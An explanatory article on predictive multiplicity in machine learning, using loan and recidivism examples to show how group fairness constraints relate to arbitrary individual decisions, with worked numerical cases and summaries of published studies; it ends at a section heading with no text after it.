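# How group fairness constraints can make individual decisions arbitrary

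## Group fairness rules, equally good models and arbitrary decisions

Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning models to sort people into two classes, such as applicants to accept and applicants to reject. A group fairness constraint requires some rate, such as the acceptance or error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Suppose a bank under such a constraint trains its lending model twice on the same records, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Both models classify 80% of applicants correctly and accept 40% of each group. One model accepts an applicant called Dana, while the other rejects her and accepts another member of her group who would also have repaid. The bank has no reason based on accuracy or group rates to prefer either model, but its choice determines whether Dana gets a loan.

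Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform about equally well make conflicting predictions for the same person. Here, a person's outcome is arbitrary when it depends on a choice that nobody has justified. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional ones, made for a known effect; conventional ones, made out of habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. Under this scheme, applying an off-the-shelf fairness method without understanding its implications is a conventional choice.

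Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) claim in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* that enforcing group fairness can increase this kind of disagreement while the usual reports of accuracy and group rates look better. They concede that this seems backwards. A constraint rules out models, so one would expect fewer acceptable models and less disagreement among them.

A case like Dana's can have several causes. The constraint may leave multiple models tied where one was previously best. The algorithm that enforces the constraint may add randomness. Or the models may have made different predictions for Dana before anyone imposed a constraint.

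### Scores, thresholds and group rates

A classifier is a function that takes a person's recorded features, such as income and past defaults, and returns a class: 1 for accept, 0 for reject. Many classifiers first compute a score h(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a person with features x has the positive outcome (here, repaying). They then compare the score with a threshold t:

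Ŷ = 1 if h(x) ≥ t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

A threshold of 0.5 suits a bank that considers both kinds of error equally bad. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula: the threshold is the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the combined cost of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection. A bank that considers a default four times as bad as losing a good customer would accept only applicants at 0.8 or above.

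Write Y for the true outcome and A for the group, 0 or 1. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank can satisfy this by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Parity also forbids a perfect predictor whenever the groups truly differ in how often they repay. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people with the same true outcome:

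P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

With y = 1, this equalizes the true positive rate, which is the bank's acceptance rate among people who would repay. With y = 0, it equalizes the false positive rate, which is the acceptance rate among people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions.

Overall accuracy equality requires only that the model be right equally often in each group:

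P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1).

It is the least used of these criteria because, according to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), it combines accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures as if the two mattered equally.

Real models seldom meet equalized odds exactly, so researchers measure the shortfall. The mean equalized odds gap, which Long and colleagues use, is

½ ( |TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |FPR₀ − FPR₁| ),

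where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and the subscript marks the group. If the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70 and the false positive rates 0.20 and 0.16, the gap is 0.07. Other researchers report the larger of the two differences, which here would be 0.10, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable.

Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type "oblivious", because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, prediction and group. Two models with the same joint statistics pass or fail together, whoever the accepted people are. (Individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, is a different kind of rule.)

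### Where a fairness intervention acts

A fairness intervention is an algorithm that changes the data, the training or the outputs so that a model meets a group fairness constraint. It can change the data by reweighting the records or by replacing the features with a representation that carries as little information about group membership as possible.

Fairness methods applied during training include the constraint or the gap in the optimization. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, do this for a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their program starts from a scoring rule fitted for accuracy, then searches among rules that are nearly as accurate for the one with the smallest difference in error rates between groups.

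Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and apply a different threshold to each group's outputs. To satisfy equalized odds, they may have to draw some of those thresholds at random. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also randomize over group-wise thresholds, aiming to change as few decisions as possible. Such methods can make a decision depend partly on chance even when the model is fixed.

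### The full set of good models and samples from it

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a stated tolerance. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In the usual form,

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h*) + ε },

where H is the kind of model (all linear classifiers, for instance), h* is the most accurate model in H and ε is the tolerance. Long and colleagues use a fixed ceiling instead, error(h) ≤ ε.

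This choice affects whether a fairness constraint can add models to the set. If the set is defined by a fixed ceiling on error, a constraint can only remove models. If the tolerance is measured from the best model that satisfies the constraint, a constraint can also add them. The best fair model is often less accurate than the best model overall, so models that were previously too inaccurate can qualify.

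Researchers can list the full set of equally good models only for some kinds of model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) names decision trees and generalized linear models as kinds where they can now enumerate or represent the set. For most other kinds they use a sample, which can miss many conflicting predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) tested this on the COMPAS data, a much-studied set of US records on defendants and their later arrests. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with varying penalties and found that the competing models among them gave conflicting predictions for 10% of people. An exact search over all linear classifiers with an error rate within one percentage point of the best found conflicting predictions for 44%. Finding few conflicts in a sample is therefore weak evidence that people's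 outcomes are stable.

Samples also differ in what the researcher varies. Long and colleagues change the seed and keep the training data fixed, while Cooper and colleagues resample the training data, drawing a new set of records from the original for each model. Changing the seed tests whether the same records could have given Dana the opposite answer, and resampling tests whether another equally representative set of records would have. Cooper and colleagues also keep every model their procedure produces, whereas a Rashomon set includes only models accurate enough to be candidates for use.

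Even within a single training run, the source of randomness that is varied affects how many models count as equally good. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that varying a network's initial weights often produced the widest spread in accuracy, so fewer models fell within a given tolerance than when varying the order of the data or which units are randomly switched off during training.

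A few decisions can change even when the model is not retrained. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the records and the threshold fixed and changed only the numerical precision of the arithmetic. Switching to faster, less precise arithmetic flipped 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics card and 39 on another, and the two groups of people affected only partly overlapped. That is about 0.02% of decisions on each card, a much smaller effect than that of choosing another model.

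### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose the bank now trains ten models, each with a different seed. Dana's scores, in ascending order, are 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, six models accept her and four reject her.

Ambiguity is the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from at least two models in the set. For one person it is either 1 or 0, and for Dana it is 1. Marx and colleagues instead count the people for whom at least one model's prediction differs from a baseline model's. The two counts agree when the baseline belongs to the set, because if two models conflict over a yes-or-no decision, one of them must also conflict with the baseline.

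Score spread is the standard deviation of one person's score across the m competing models:

s = √( Σ (hⱼ − h̄)² / (m − 1) ),

where hⱼ is the score from model j and h̄ is the mean. Dana's mean is 0.55 and the squared deviations add up to 0.1274. Dividing by nine and taking the root gives a spread of about 0.12.

Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same learning process give a person the same prediction. With B models, of which B₀ reject and B₁ accept, Cooper and colleagues estimate it as

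1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is the fraction of model pairs that agree on a decision. Ten models make 45 pairs. Four of the models disagree with the other six about Dana, so 4 × 6 = 24 pairs disagree and 21 agree, which gives a self-consistency of 21/45, or 0.47. An even split would give 0.44, and with many models the minimum approaches 0.5, the rate at which two fair coin flips match. Singh and Castillo extend the measure to any finite set of models, regardless of where the models came from.

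Two more applicants, Omar and Ruth, show how far the measures can come apart.

| Applicant | Scores from ten models | Accept / reject | Ambiguity | Score spread | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | ten values from 0.38 to 0.71 | 6 / 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Omar | 0.51 nine times, 0.49 once | 9 / 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.80 |
| Ruth | 0.60 five times, 0.90 five times | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

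Ruth has the widest spread but no conflict. Omar and Dana count equally toward ambiguity, although nine in ten models accept Omar. Ambiguity also depends heavily on the number of models trained, since adding a model can create conflicts but cannot remove them.

Score spread can also mislead, because some fairness interventions return only 0 or 1. If Dana's ten models did that, her spread would rise from 0.12 to 0.52 even though no decision changed. A fair comparison must convert the original models' scores to 0 or 1 as well. Long and colleagues include one such comparison.

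The measures also respond differently when a constraint shrinks the set of models, and by some of them arbitrariness can increase. Ganesh and colleagues record in their table of metrics that ambiguity can only fall or stay the same as models drop out, while score spread and self-consistency can rise or fall. Suppose nine models accept Omar and one rejects him, and a constraint disqualifies five of the nine. His self-consistency falls from 0.80 to 0.60, so his outcome now depends more on which model is drawn.

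### A short history of the idea

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) introduced the term "Rashomon Effect" for the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. For example, there are roughly 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of them usually fit within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The concern at the time was explanation, because the solutions differed on which variables matter and comparing their accuracy could not show which was right.

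In a 2020 machine learning conference paper, Marx and colleagues shifted the concern from explanations to the people affected by predictions. They defined predictive multiplicity, in which models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions, and measured it on eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from linear classifiers whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. They also proved that more conflict is possible when the best model is less accurate, because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong.

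One of their results already involved group fairness. On the COMPAS data, they tried to choose among the near-best models by picking the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, but 102 competing models were also within 1% of the best on that criterion.

Long and colleagues then studied what happens when developers enforce group fairness instead of using it to break ties, and reported more disagreement after several interventions on education and census data. Later papers have tended to state this finding more strongly. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026), for instance, cites their work for the claim that group fairness metrics can enlarge the space of alternative models, which applies to the constraint itself as well as the algorithms that enforce it.

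By contrast, Singh and Castillo's search produced 78 scoring rules that mostly agreed about individuals despite having quite different weights. The rules had similar accuracy and similarly small error gaps between groups. Two rules drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo suggest that the fairness requirement may be part of the reason, along with a requirement that signs of rehabilitation never raise a risk score, because both restrict which models qualify.

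## How a fairness constraint can replace one best model with several

To show how a constraint can create disagreement between models, Long and colleagues use a population in which each person has a single number x and a model is a threshold on x. Without a fairness constraint, the single threshold with the fewest errors is 0, which has a mean equalized odds gap of 0.15. When they limit the gap to 0.1, that threshold is ruled out, and two others, one on each side of 0, tie for the fewest errors among those still allowed. These two also have the same gap, but they give different decisions to everyone whose x lies between them.

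A fairness constraint can leave two best thresholds because the gap between the groups' true and false positive rates shrinks as the threshold becomes very low or very high. A very low threshold accepts everyone and a very high one accepts nobody, so in either case the rates are the same for both groups. The gap is widest somewhere in between. If it is widest near the most accurate threshold, a limit on the gap rules out the middle of the range and leaves two separate ranges, each with its own best threshold.

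### Twenty applicants in four bins

A smaller example lets the reader check every step. It uses the gap in acceptance rates (statistical parity) instead of equalized odds. Twenty applicants, ten from group A and ten from group B, fall into four score bins.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qualified, both groups together | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

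A model is a cutoff that applies to both groups, so there are five possible rules.

| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Acceptance gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Accept bin 4 only | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Accept bins 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Accept bins 2 to 4 | 9 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Accept everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The single best rule accepts bins 3 and 4. It makes four errors, rejecting the two qualified people in bin 2 and accepting the two unqualified people in bin 3. Limiting the acceptance gap to 0.3 rules it out and leaves two rules tied for best with five errors each. The strict rule rejects everyone in bins 2 and 3, including five qualified people, while the lenient rule accepts everyone in those bins, including five unqualified people. The two rules therefore disagree about ten of the 20 applicants. This is the most that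 two rules with five errors each can disagree, because one of them must be wrong about each person they treat differently.

A small change in the data can break an exact tie, but the example still matters in practice because of near ties. Suppose there are 100 times as many people, so that the tied rules each make 500 errors in a population of 2,000, and one more person in bin 3 turns out to be qualified. The lenient rule now makes 499 errors and the strict one 501, so there is again a single best fair rule. But the difference is 0.1 percentage points, and few developers would treat that as a reason to decide 1,000 people's applications one way or the other.

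### What the constraint can enlarge

Long and colleagues describe the effect in two ways. They say that a constraint can enlarge the set of optimal models, which is true of both examples. They also say that non-convex constraints can "increase the number of feasible classifiers at a given fairness and accuracy level". If the kind of model and the ceiling on error stay fixed, this second claim is false. Let H be the kind of model, c the ceiling and δ the limit on the gap:

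G = { h in H : error(h) ≤ c }

F = { h in H : error(h) ≤ c and gap(h) ≤ δ }.

Every model in F is also in G, so the constraint can't add a model. Any two models in F that give Dana different predictions are also in G, so ambiguity can't rise. In the bins, three rules make at most five errors, and they give conflicting predictions to the ten people in bins 2 and 3. With the constraint, two of these rules remain and still give conflicting predictions to the same ten people, so ambiguity is 50% with or without it.

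This applies to the Rashomon set as Long and colleagues define it, because they use a fixed ceiling. It also applies to Ganesh and colleagues' broader definition, under which two models belong together if they are close on every performance measure in a list. Adding a fairness measure to the list can only separate models. The claim in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* that group fairness metrics expand the space of alternatives can therefore be true only in some other sense of "expand".

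The argument doesn't cover self-consistency, which can fall when models are removed, as it did for Omar. Before the constraint is applied, one in three pairs of rules agrees about each of the ten people in the middle bins, so their self-consistency is 0.33. The constraint removes the compromise rule, and their self-consistency falls to 0.

It also depends on H staying the same. Many fairness interventions return rules that the original training could not have produced, such as one with a separate threshold for each group or one that decides partly by lottery. The models available after the intervention are then not a subset of those available before it. Any new disagreement comes from this wider range of rules, and would not appear if a developer simply discarded unfair models.

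One of three things that can grow under a fairness constraint is the set of exactly optimal models, which goes from one rule to two in the bins.

A fairness constraint can also lead to several models when any model within a tolerance of the best fair model's accuracy is acceptable. The limit on error rises by as much as the constraint reduces the best achievable accuracy, so less accurate models can qualify. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives one to three percentage points of accuracy as a typical tolerance.

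How much the ceiling on error rises depends on the data. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, fitted models to the Adult dataset of US census records under various limits on the acceptance gap. Accuracy was 80.8% with a limit of 0.14 and 79.1% with a limit of zero. That loss of 1.7 points is about as large as the usual tolerance, so it could roughly double the room for error. On two other datasets, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that the acceptance gap could be closed completely with a loss of less than half a point of accuracy, which leaves much less room for this effect.

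Dai and colleagues also give a definition that allows an exact count of the models. They treat any assignment of decisions to people as a model and call the resulting set the largest possible Rashomon set. If p is a person's true probability of being qualified, the most accurate rule accepts people with p above 0.5, and reversing its decision about one person adds |2p − 1| expected errors. A model belongs to the set if the expected errors added by its reversals total no more than the tolerance.

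Suppose the chance of being qualified is 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 in bins 1 to 4, in both groups. Reversing a decision in bin 2 or 3 adds 0.2 errors on average, which lowers accuracy among 20 people by one percentage point. Reversing one in bin 1 or 4 adds a whole error and lowers accuracy by five points. The best fair model needs one reversal, either rejecting one of the three group A people in bin 3 or accepting one of the three group B people in bin 2, so there are six equally good models. The following counts show how many models fall within various tolerances of the best model that the rules allow in each case.

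| Tolerance (percentage points) | Models without constraint | Models with gap at most 0.3 | Ambiguity without constraint | Ambiguity with gap at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 11 | 21 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 56 | 101 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 176 | 196 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 386 | 390 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 648 | 553 | 100% | 90% |

The constraint can push either number up or down. At a tolerance of one point it nearly doubles the number of models while the number of people with conflicting predictions falls from ten to six, because reversals that would widen the gap are no longer available. At four points the higher ceiling lets in models that reverse a decision in an outer bin, and ambiguity jumps. At five points the constraint reduces both. So even when the tolerance moves with the best fair model, "more models" and "more people with conflicting predictions" are separate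 claims, and neither holds in general. (Many of these models treat two people in the same bin and group differently. Dai and colleagues point out that ordinary training may be unable to reach some models in their set.)

Most other recent theory about sets of good models addresses different questions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers can now compute guaranteed ranges for the fairness of models in a Rashomon set without listing the models. That work starts from accuracy and examines how fair a model can be. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) is more closely related because it studies the set of all models that preserve a property such as a bounded audit error. However, it examines how hard that set is to learn, not how much its members disagree.

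Finally, the constraint can widen the range of models that a training procedure returns. Suppose a procedure starts from a random rule in the bins and moves one bin at a time as long as errors fall. Without the constraint, it always ends by accepting bins 3 and 4. If it can't pass through a rule that breaks the limit, it ends by accepting only bin 4 from a strict start and bins 2 to 4 from a lenient start. The random seed then decides the outcome for ten people, even though there are fewer models under the ceiling of five errors than without the constraint.

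This sense is the closest to what Long and colleagues measure. They train models with a randomized procedure and keep those below the error ceiling, rather than listing every model that qualifies. Singh and Castillo likewise separate disagreement within a Rashomon set from disagreement that comes from the data or the learning procedure. A finding that retrained fair models disagree more is therefore compatible with the subset argument, because it doesn't show that the constraint created new acceptable models. Long and colleagues leave open what happens when training is deterministic, as it is for many convex problems.

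### Where the non-convexity comes from

Long and colleagues attribute the extra models to the non-convexity of group fairness constraints. A set is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members. The set of thresholds that satisfy the limit in the bins is not convex, because accepting only bin 4 and accepting bins 2 to 4 are both allowed, but the cutoff halfway between them is not.

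The answer changes if a model is allowed to use randomness. A rule can then be described by f(x), the probability that it accepts a person with features x. Averaging two rules is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose which one to apply, and the resulting error rate and acceptance rates are the averages of the two rules' rates. A coin toss between the strict and the lenient rule makes five errors on average and has a gap of 0.3, so it satisfies the limit.

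Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, show that this holds for the common criteria. The differences between groups in acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all linear in f. Limiting the absolute value of a linear quantity leaves a convex set of rules, and so does limiting the mean equalized odds gap, which averages two such absolute values. The non-convexity in the threshold example therefore comes from describing models by a single cutoff. Zeng and colleagues note that fairness measures are also often non-convex in a model's internal parameters, and sometimes not differentiable, which makes training harder.

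Convexity means the set of fair models can't split into disconnected regions, but several models can still tie for best. For example, a rule could always accept bin 4 and accept people in bins 2 and 3 with probability q. For every value of q, this rule makes five errors on average and has a gap of 0.3, so allowing randomness turns two tied rules into infinitely many.

Separate cutoffs for the two groups help more. With the same probabilities as before, the bank can meet the limit at 4.6 expected errors, either by raising group A's cutoff to reject A's three people in bin 3 or by lowering group B's to accept B's three people in bin 2. Those two rules disagree about six people instead of ten. If the bank may also draw lots, it needs to change only one of the six decisions, and expected errors fall to 4.2. There is still a tie, because rejecting someone from A adds as many expected errors as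 accepting someone from B.

### When the best fair rule is unique

This tie disappears when scores vary continuously. Suppose that both groups are the same size, that scores are spread evenly around 0.5 in each, and that the bank must narrow the acceptance gap by ten percentage points. It could raise group A's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 and leave group B's alone. Turning away the first few people would add almost no errors, because they are about as likely to repay as to default, but each further increase in the threshold would add more, for a total of one extra error per 100 people in group A. Moving A's threshold to 0.55 and B's to 0.45 would add only a quarter of an error per 100 people in each group. The number of extra errors grows with the square of the distance a threshold moves, so splitting the change evenly is the only best choice.

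In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that, under certain conditions, there is one best rule for deciding which defendants to detain before trial if the rule must satisfy statistical parity, and one if it must have equal false positive rates. Each rule is unique apart from differences that have zero probability of affecting anyone, and each applies one threshold per group. The proof assumes that detaining someone has a fixed cost, that it has a benefit if the person would otherwise commit a violent crime, and that the decision maker knows each person's true risk. It also requires that the rule can use a person's group and that risk scores have a positive density over the whole range from 0 to 1, so that no single score is shared by a positive fraction of people and no part of the range is empty.

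Under statistical parity, the rule must detain the same share α of each group, so the best rule detains the riskiest share α in each. As α grows, each additional detainee is less risky than the last, so the benefit rises more and more slowly while the cost rises at a constant rate. The benefit minus the cost therefore peaks at a single value of α.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that when false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule sets a risk threshold for each group. Any other rule detains some people while releasing riskier people from the same group. Swapping some of them would prevent more crime without changing the false positive rate.

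Their theorem shows that a fairness constraint alone is not enough to produce a tie. It doesn't conflict with the example from Long and colleagues, who use one threshold for both groups and limit the average of two error-rate gaps.

Zeng and colleagues give the thresholds when the law or the bank tolerates some gap. If A is the group with the higher acceptance rate, and the two groups make up shares p_A and p_B of the population, the thresholds are

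T_A = ½ + t / (2p_A) and T_B = ½ − t / (2p_B),

where t is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. They obtain a unique t if there are enough people near the thresholds, although Zeng and colleagues also point out that the treatment of people exactly on a threshold is generally not unique. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold rule for statistical parity and for equal true positive rates.

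In the binned example, t = 0.1 puts the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.4, which are the scores of A's people in bin 3 and B's people in bin 2. The acceptance gap is 0.4 for any smaller t and −0.2 for any larger one. To get a gap of 0.3, the bank has to accept some people whose scores equal a threshold and reject others, and the formula doesn't specify which. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that the best rule sometimes has to randomize at the thresholds for this reason. Scores based on a few yes-or-no features, or rounded to a ten-point scale, often give many people the same value.

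Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match across groups. Hardt and colleagues show that if only the true positive rates must match and scores are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough. To match the false positive rates as well, the bank may have to choose between thresholds at random. Hardt and colleagues prove that an optimal rule exists, but it isn't always unique.

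Suppose the best rates that both groups can reach are a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and that group B reaches them with a single threshold. Group A's scores are more informative. A lenient threshold gives A a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.36, and a strict one gives 0.4 and 0.16. The bank can match B's rates by applying the lenient threshold with probability 5/6 and otherwise rejecting the applicant. It can also match them by applying the strict threshold with probability 5/6 and otherwise accepting the applicant. Both policies make the same number of errors, but A's strongest applicant has a one in six chance of rejection under the first policy and is certain to get the loan under the second.

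Even when the best rule is unique, developers may be unable to use or find it. Dai and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether, and how far, US law permits methods that use protected characteristics to reduce disparities. A bank that must apply one threshold to everyone faces the same situation as in the first example.

Even when one rule is uniquely best, other rules can also be almost as accurate. In the example with evenly spread scores, moving only group A's threshold lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point compared with the even split, yet it changes the decisions for 5% of each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend their density condition as weak because smoothing any distribution of scores by an arbitrarily small amount will satisfy it. But such slight smoothing only turns exact ties between rules into tiny differences in accuracy.

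The theorems also assume that the true probabilities are known. A bank has to estimate them, and two training runs can give Dana different scores. Each set of scores may have its own unique pair of fair thresholds, and Dana may be above her threshold in one set and below it in the other. Zeng and colleagues repeated their experiment on the Adult data 1,000 times. With the limit set to zero, the standard deviation was only 0.1 percentage points for accuracy and 0.3 points for the acceptance gap. The group results were therefore stable, but these figures would be the same if each repetition had accepted different people.

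## Why equal group rates leave open who is accepted

A group's acceptance rate depends on how many members a model accepts, not on which ones. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a loan, and a model accepts six of the men and four of the women. To equalize the acceptance rates, the bank must change at least two decisions. It can accept two of the six rejected women (15 ways), reject two of the six accepted men (15 ways), or accept one more woman and reject one man (6 × 6 = 36 ways). In total, 66 different pairs of changes would equalize the rates.

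If two developers each picked one of the 66 options at random, there would be a 68% chance that their choices had nobody in common. If the bank is willing to change any number of decisions, it has 184,756 ways to accept equal numbers of men and women.

Equalized odds narrows the options but leaves many. The bank can swap an accepted woman for a rejected one whenever both would repay or both would default, without changing the group rates or the accuracy. Dana lost her loan in such a swap.

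### When accuracy settles the choice

Comparing accuracy can rule out most of the 66 options. As in the four-bin example, reversing a decision adds |2p − 1| expected errors, so reversals near p = 0.5 add the fewest. Suppose the rejected women have probabilities of 0.48, 0.44, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the accepted men 0.53, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The most accurate option is to accept the woman at 0.48 and reject the man at 0.53, which adds 0.10 expected errors. Only four other options come within one percentage point of its accuracy, and the only other people whose decisions they reverse are the woman at 0.44 and the man at 0.60.

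*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the same approach and notes that it gives a unique answer only if no two people have the same probability. If a coarse score puts all six women at 0.4 and all six men at 0.6, each of the 66 options adds 0.4 expected errors.

A practical limit can narrow the options even when accuracy doesn't. To equalize the group rates, a bank with money for exactly ten loans has to accept one more woman and reject one man, which leaves 36 options.

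### Ten accurate models that conflict about everyone

Long and colleagues prove that a set of models can be accurate and perfectly fair by a group measure and still have the highest possible ambiguity. A small version of their construction uses two groups of 50 people, each divided into ten blocks of five. Model 1 is wrong about the first block in each group and right about everyone else, model 2 is wrong about the second block in each group, and so on up to model 10. Each model makes five errors in each group, so all ten are 90% accurate in both groups and satisfy overall accuracy equality exactly. But ambiguity is 100%, because for every person one model is wrong and the other nine are right.

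The general result covers any error rate ε up to 0.5 and any number of models greater than 1/ε. For some dataset, that many models can each have an error rate of at most ε, satisfy the constraint perfectly and together give everyone a conflicting prediction. (The proof uses more than 1/ε models because groups may not divide evenly, in which case an extra model has to cover the people left over.)

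For statistical parity, Long and colleagues arrange the errors differently. Suppose each group has ten people who would repay and ten who would default, and each of ten models is wrong about one person of each kind in each group. In each group, a model then rejects one person who would repay and accepts one who would default, so the acceptance rate stays at 50%. These models also satisfy equalized odds, because each has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. Requiring equalized odds as well would therefore not have prevented the conflicts.

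None of this shows that a fairness constraint increases disagreement. If the bank required 90% accuracy without the fairness constraint, the same ten models would qualify and ambiguity would still be 100%. Long and colleagues describe fairness and ambiguity as orthogonal, meaning that neither determines the other. They also illustrate the opposite case, with two unfair models that make the same errors and so never conflict.

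The 100% figure also depends on having ten models. Any two of them disagree about only 20% of people, and each person's self-consistency is 0.80, the same as Omar's. When models disagree about a person, at least one of them is wrong, so full ambiguity requires at least ten models if each has a 10% error rate, and at least 100 if each has a 1% error rate.

The construction is also artificial because each model is exactly right outside its own block. The proof therefore has to assume that people with identical features always have the same outcome. A majority vote of the ten models would be right about everyone, which no lender can expect from real models.

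### How much real interventions overlap

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tested whether real fairness interventions change decisions about the same people. They used five datasets: the Adult and COMPAS data, a Dutch census, records of bank customers and records of credit defaults. They trained a neural network for accuracy alone on each dataset, then applied five interventions for statistical parity and three for equalized odds, choosing settings that aimed for similar accuracy and fairness. For each intervention, they identified the people whose decision differed from the original network's.

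On every dataset, less than 9% of the people affected by at least one intervention were affected by all of them. On the credit data, the figure for statistical parity was below 2%.

This measure can be low just because some interventions change many more decisions than others. On the credit data, one intervention changed 0.4% of decisions on average and another changed 18.4%, so their overlap could not have been much above 2% even if the second had changed every decision the first did. The Adult result is stronger evidence that the interventions affect different people, because the averages there ranged from 8.6% to 18.9%, so an overlap of about 45% was possible.

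The models also differed in accuracy. On the Adult data, a method called exponentiated gradient produced a model that was 77.0% accurate, while the models from three of the other interventions for statistical parity were between 81.7% and 83.2% accurate. A bank would have a good reason to avoid the least accurate model, so disagreement with it is weak evidence of arbitrariness.

Krco and colleagues also ran each intervention ten times to see whether it would affect the same people each time. The table gives the percentage of all decisions that each intervention for statistical parity changed.

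| Intervention | What it alters | Adult, average run | Adult, in all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | outputs | 11.17 | 11.17 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Group thresholds | outputs | 8.57 | 8.49 | 15.98 | 13.52 |
| Adversarial debiasing | training | 11.55 | 4.15 | 16.54 | 1.51 |
| Learned representation | data | 11.66 | 2.40 | 24.51 | 3.25 |
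| Exponentiated gradient | training | 18.89 | 0.06 | 31.12 | 29.70 |

On the Adult data, the reject option method changed the same 11.2% of decisions in every run. Exponentiated gradient changed 18.9% in an average run, but almost none of those changes occurred in every run.

Requiring the same change in all ten runs is a strict test. Someone with a 90% chance of a changed decision in each run has only a 35% chance of a change in all ten. The Adult figures for adversarial debiasing would fit a population in which 13% of people each had an 89% chance of a change per run, so their decisions would be fairly stable across runs. The figures for exponentiated gradient would fit a population in which 36% of people each had a 53% chance, so their decisions would be close to a coin toss.

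A method's stability can depend on which fairness constraint it enforces. On COMPAS, exponentiated gradient repeated nearly all its changes across runs when it enforced statistical parity. When it enforced equalized odds, it changed 29.9% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.07% of decisions changed in all ten runs. The group-threshold method was also less stable on the Adult data under equalized odds, which can require random thresholds. It changed 4.6% of decisions in an average run, and 1.6% of decisions changed in every run.

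The stability figures don't isolate the effect of the fairness constraint, because they include no comparison with retraining the original network alone. For methods that train a new model, some of the variation may be ordinary training variation. The reject option and group-threshold methods avoid that variation because they adjust the outputs of an already trained network. If a bank retrained that network, these methods could also affect different people.

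### The FRAME checklist

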